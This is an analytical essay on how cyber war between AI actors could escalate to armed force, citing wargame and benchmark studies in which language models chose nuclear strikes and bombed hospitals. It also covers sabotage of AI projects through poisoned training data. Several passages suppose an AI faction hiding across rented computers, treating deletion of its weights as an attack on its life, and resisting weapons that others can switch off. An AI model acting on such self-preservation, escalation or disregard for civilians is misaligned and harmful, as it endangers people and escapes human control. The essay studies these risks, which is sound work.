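Secrecy has given leaders an excuse not to respond, and some survey evidence suggests that people want less retaliation when the culprit is hard to identify. An AI system with no voters needs no excuse, but it might still worry about looking weak to its rivals. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. One model justified a large nuclear escalation by saying that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Its instructions had mentioned that other powers were watching. Models can evidently become concerned about reputation when prompted, but we don't know whether they would otherwise.

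The value of intelligence is a reason for restraint that should carry over better to AI actors, at least early in a rivalry. An AI actor would badly want to know how capable its rival was becoming, and an intruder inside the rival's training computers learns more by not disrupting them. Human intruders have often held back in this way, as Russia did with most of its SolarWinds access. But they had spent months getting in. If an AI system could find another way in within hours, it would lose little by giving up its access to carry out an attack.

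Whether AI systems would share people's reluctance to answer cyberattacks with physical force is harder to predict, because nobody is sure why people have it. If it comes from fear, or from having seen footage of bombed buildings, an AI system may not have it. Language models learn from text written by people who treat cyber and physical attacks differently, so they may recognise the distinction, but recognising it does not ensure restraint. All three of Payne's models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a different kind of step, yet at least one side took that step in 95% of the games. An AI system might even consider the deletion of its weights more serious than the bombing of an empty airfield.

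Fear of nuclear war would still restrain a state that relies on AI, since its cities would still be at risk. An AI faction spread across rented computers in twenty countries would offer no obvious target for nuclear retaliation. But it would have a reason to avoid nuclear war for as long as it depended on electricity, replacement chips and people to maintain its machines, since such a war could destroy all of these.

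### Reasons to keep the fight in networks

AI could make it easier to identify attackers. France took four weeks to blame Iran for the refrigerator attacks, whereas an AI system might compare an intruder's code and habits with thousands of earlier cases in minutes. Fewer victims would then retaliate against the wrong country. But attackers could also use AI to imitate someone else's habits, and identifying attackers quickly would remove the time in which tempers cool. Nobody has shown whether the benefits or the risks would be larger.

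Better forecasting could also help. War costs both sides something, so if both could foresee how it would end, they would do better to agree on roughly that outcome without fighting. Payne's results give this mixed support. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. But in those games, GPT-5.2's opponents also learned to predict that it would hold back, and exploited this so thoroughly that it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, opponents wrongly expected the same restraint. Gemini 3 Flash twice cited it just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. Accurate forecasts of a cautious opponent can therefore encourage aggression, and forecasts based on past restraint can fail just when the opponent becomes desperate.

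Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that a victim that can easily answer a cyberattack in kind within the hour has less need to send bombers. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournament made tit-for-tat famous, recommends making each reply slightly milder than the attack it answers. In Healey and Singh's terms, this keeps the gain below 1, so the exchange dies out. But the two sides have to measure harm in the same way. Axelrod (2022), in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, points out that conflict in networks has no obvious equivalent of the first nuclear explosion, and that rivals may disagree about what counts as a serious step, so a reply that the sender considers mild may look like an escalation to the other side.

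AI actors would also share an interest in keeping physical infrastructure intact. Both might buy chips from the same few factories, and the winner could take over the loser's data centres if they hadn't been bombed. This interest is strongest when both sides expect to keep using the infrastructure. It didn't stop Iranian drones from hitting Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, presumably because Iran had little use for them.

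### How it could spread to armed force

An AI actor that was losing a cyber war would have a strong reason to use any other weapons it had. Suppose A's systems are better at hacking, and each week they disable another tenth of B's computers. B still has missiles, but if it waits, it may lose the computers that aim them. It therefore has a reason to fire while it can, much as Chinese leaders would in Acton's scenario of American hackers interrupting their launch orders. Data centres would be easy targets to find, because they are large and use a lot of power. A one-sided cyber victory could therefore be more dangerous than a stalemate. The main exception would be if the loser had no armed forces and no ally willing to fight for it.

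The speed of cyber exchanges could also lead to armed force. An official who needs half an hour to read a summary and consult a lawyer can't approve each move in an exchange that takes seconds. Either the machines wait and suffer damage, or officials authorise replies in advance, as human players did in wargames when hackers threatened their nuclear command. Suppose B's leaders tell its systems to strike A's data centres if B loses 30% of its computing capacity within an hour. If a software fault at a shared supplier then knocked out 35%, B's systems would follow the rule and strike A, starting a war that nobody had chosen.

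Payne built accidents of this kind into the simulation, which sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one. Only the model that had chosen the action knew the change was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that an accident raised to the top of the scale. Payne set the odds of an accident, so their frequency isn't evidence about real systems. The games do show how little room for error remains once two sides are near the top of the scale.

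### Sabotage as a way to deter AI projects

One prominent proposal would rely on attacks against AI systems to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They fear that one state will build an AI system far more capable than anyone else's. That state might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate its rivals. They argue that because either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, the rivals will try to disable the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none should attempt such a project.

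The methods form an escalation ladder. States begin by spying on a project's staff and computers. Next they sabotage it secretly, for example by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. They can then attack openly through networks, deleting code or disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. The last steps are armed attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think armed attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to armed ones. They say this standoff already exists, but that governments would have to maintain it carefully.

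States have sabotaged their rivals' weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. It agrees that threats of sabotage may become the default, but adds that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. In each of these cases only one side did the sabotaging, so none of them tested that condition, and the German case took place during a world war. They are evidence that states will sabotage a weapon they fear, but not that mutual threats of sabotage keep the peace.

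*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a more specific criticism. If AI helps developers monitor their own systems more closely, covert sabotage may stop working. If their projects also become very resistant to cyberattack, missiles will be the only threat left, and the standoff will be dangerously unstable. A state that could once have slowed a rival's project covertly would then have to either bomb it or accept it.

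Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state can fully protect a large AI project, because burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave it exposed to insiders and hackers. They also suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But they want developers to protect their model weights from terrorists, and many defences against terrorist hackers also hinder those working for a rival government. An agreement that kept projects open to attack by rival governments but closed to terrorists would be difficult to write and harder to verify.

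Covert sabotage is a further problem for the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur hide. For the same reason, a government whose training run fails by chance may suspect sabotage and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want each step on the escalation ladder to be clear, so that nobody misreads an attack, but an attack that looks like a technical fault can't serve as a clear warning. And because any one rival could disable a project, the most nervous government would in effect decide how much progress everyone else could make.

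The proposal concerns human governments. If the project were itself an AI actor, the lower steps would lose much of their value as warnings, because a state that loses a training run can try again next year, while an AI system whose rival is quietly degrading its weights may see the first act of sabotage as an attempt to kill it.

### Ten thousand operations

Even if each operation were very safe, AI actors might carry out so many that the small risks added up. Suppose each operation has a 0.01% chance of drawing an armed response. The figure is invented, but it is cautious in one respect, because 272 operations without an armed response would not rule out a risk about 100 times higher. At about 16 operations a year, the pace in the incident records, we would expect one armed response every 625 years.

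AI actors might carry out 10,000 operations in a month. If the operations are independent, the chance of at least one armed response is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Keeping that chance below 5% would require a risk per operation of about 1 in 200,000. No government could confirm a risk that low from experience, because a single failure might start the war it was trying to avoid.

The result depends heavily on independence and on a constant risk. The table changes one assumption at a time.

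| Assumption about the 10,000 operations | Chance of at least one armed response |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a 0.01% risk each | 63% |
| Victim makes one decision, with a 0.01% risk, about each campaign of 100 | 1% |
| A one-in-ten chance of a crisis, with a 0.1% risk per operation in a crisis and none otherwise | 10% |
| Risk halves after every 1,000 operations | 18% |
| Risk grows by a fifth after every 1,000 operations | 93% |

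Correlation lowers the chance of force if the average risk stays the same. In the crisis example, force is almost certain if there is a crisis and impossible if there isn't, so the total chance is about the chance of a crisis. But if the rivals face a one-in-ten chance of a crisis every year, the chance of force over ten years is back up to 65%. Correlated failures also happen together, so if thousands of copies of one model share the same mistaken estimate of how much a rival will tolerate, they may all go too far on the same day.

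Learning can lower or raise the risk. Rivals that find out which operations the other side ignores can stick to those, as cyber persistence theorists expect, and the risk per operation falls. If it halves after every 1,000 operations, the total risk never rises much above 18%, however long the contest lasts. But attackers who go unpunished may try something worse. Human rivals seem to have done both, since their operations have become bolder over thirty years, yet victims have still rarely used force.

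It is also unclear what should count as one operation. Valeriano and Jensen count a whole campaign as one. The 1% figure may be the better guide if a human leader still makes one decision about each campaign of 100 automated attacks, but the 63% figure is closer if a machine makes a separate decision about each intrusion.

### What simulations with language models show

The ideal experiment would put AI systems in a crisis, give half of them cyber weapons and compare how much force each half used. Simulations with language models have mostly been about nuclear weapons instead.

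The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises and partly repeats. In each simulation, eight imaginary countries, all played by the same language model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The simulations began with a cyberattack, an invasion or no incident. All five models tested escalated early, whatever the starting point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the available actions included cyberattacks, and that most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, though peaceful actions were more common. Every country had the same list of actions, so the study can't show whether a cyber option takes the place of force.

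Elbaum and Panter found that the tendency to escalate was easy to change, at least in one small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to think about de-escalation before each move, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons, which it had occasionally done before. An instruction to keep a fight within computer networks would presumably be just as easy to write, but someone else could remove it.

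*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on foreign policy questions. It classed a cyber response in advance as a middle option, milder than any use of force, on the basis of research about human governments. Because the test assumes a firebreak between cyber operations and force, a model that chose the middle option would not be evidence for one.

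Payne's scale had 30 steps, from surrender to the destruction of cities, and none of them was a cyberattack, so the games show only how firmly the models kept to other thresholds. They kept to them less firmly under pressure. GPT-5.2 used at least one nuclear weapon in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model ever chose one of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. But the game rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and some of the instructions came close to requiring it. In one scenario, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably survive.

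Models look much more cautious when they answer a single question with no points to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, though they threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. The options again included no cyber operation. In another single-decision test, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the model advises the only nuclear-armed country in a dispute over a resource. Its options range from diplomacy to conventional attack to a nuclear launch, and they also include no cyber operation. Some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, even though the language has nothing to do with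 the crisis.

The models' inconsistency may matter more than their average behavior. In the 2026 benchmark, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of them it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that crosses a threshold in one run out of a thousand will almost certainly cross it if it faces the same decision 10,000 times, but a human adviser who consults it twice will probably never find out. None of these models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the percentages may be out of date, but anyone relying on an AI system's restraint would still need to know how it behaves in its rarest runs.

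### People caught in the middle

A war could stay entirely within networks and still kill a great many people, because the combatants would be fighting over machines that everyone else uses. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would spare the population, but their list of targets includes the power plants nearby, which may also supply homes and hospitals. Code can spread beyond its target, as NotPetya did. A defender may also deliberately cut off people's internet access, as Iran's government did in the first hours of the 2026 war.

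In a rich country of 50 million people, roughly 10,000 die in an ordinary week. If repeated cyberattacks alone disrupted power, water and medical supplies enough to raise the death rate by a fifth, 2,000 more people would die each week, or 20,000 in ten weeks. Most of them would be old or ill, and it would be hard to tell which deaths the war had caused. These figures are only an illustration, since no cyber campaign has done anything like this.

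AI actors' shared interest in physical infrastructure would only partly protect people. Both sides might spare chip factories and the main power lines, but they would not need clean drinking water, refrigerated food or insulin. A government that relies on AI has reason to protect these things for its own citizens. An AI system with no ties to a population would protect them only if it cared about people or needed their cooperation.

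Simulations give some reason to worry that AI systems would take too little care to spare civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated air conflicts with three older models. Llama-3.1 attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about one third and Gemini-2.5 in about one sixth. All three also hit targets with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations and ports, about 15 to 17 times per simulation. The models could also choose cyber operations, but the analysis covers only bombings. A model that will bomb a power station may be at least as willing to shut one down with a cyberattack, though this is a guess.

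If both sides were confident that a war would stay in networks, it could also do more harm to bystanders, because the two sides might fight for months instead of stopping early for fear of being bombed. A bystander country that was losing thousands of people a week might then decide to bomb the data centres on both sides.

### Weapons that can be switched off

Axelrod's proposal could limit both kinds of escalation. Countries would design cyber weapons that they can turn off, and control them centrally so that nobody can obstruct an order to stop. They would also announce that their weapons and plans "include the capacity to de-escalate their effects once employed". A government can show that it wants to calm a crisis by sending its bombers back to base, but outsiders can't see hackers standing down. If the government turned off a cyber weapon that had disabled a port, outsiders could see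 the port's computers come back on.

An attacker that can stop a cyberattack can't always undo the damage. It can restore a port's data if it encrypted the data and kept the key, but not if it wiped the data. If it restores a city's power after a week, some patients will already have died because of the outage.

The main objection is that a reversible attack is a weak signal of determination. A threat is convincing when a bluffer would not have been willing to make it, but a bluffer could easily launch an attack that requires little sacrifice and can end at any moment. Fischerkeller has a similar worry, that a reversible attack could embolden a rival. An attacker that wants to look determined may therefore prefer to do permanent damage.

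The objection is sound for signals of resolve, but Axelrod is mainly concerned with signals of restraint. Reversibility helps with those, because the attacker can bargain as long as it holds the key, and handing the key over is a real concession. A state could also combine a reversible attack with another costly step, such as a public commitment, to show both restraint and resolve. No experiment has tested how rivals would read such a combination.

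A war between AI actors would put more strain on the scheme. Central control is slow, so each side would be tempted to let its weapons act on their own. The enemy could also look for the channel that lets an owner turn a weapon off. If one side destroys the other's computers, it may destroy the only system that could have called off attacks already under way. A neutral third party could hold a spare key in case the owner is destroyed. But both sides would have to trust the holder, and an actor fighting for its survival may not want a weapon that someone else can switch off.
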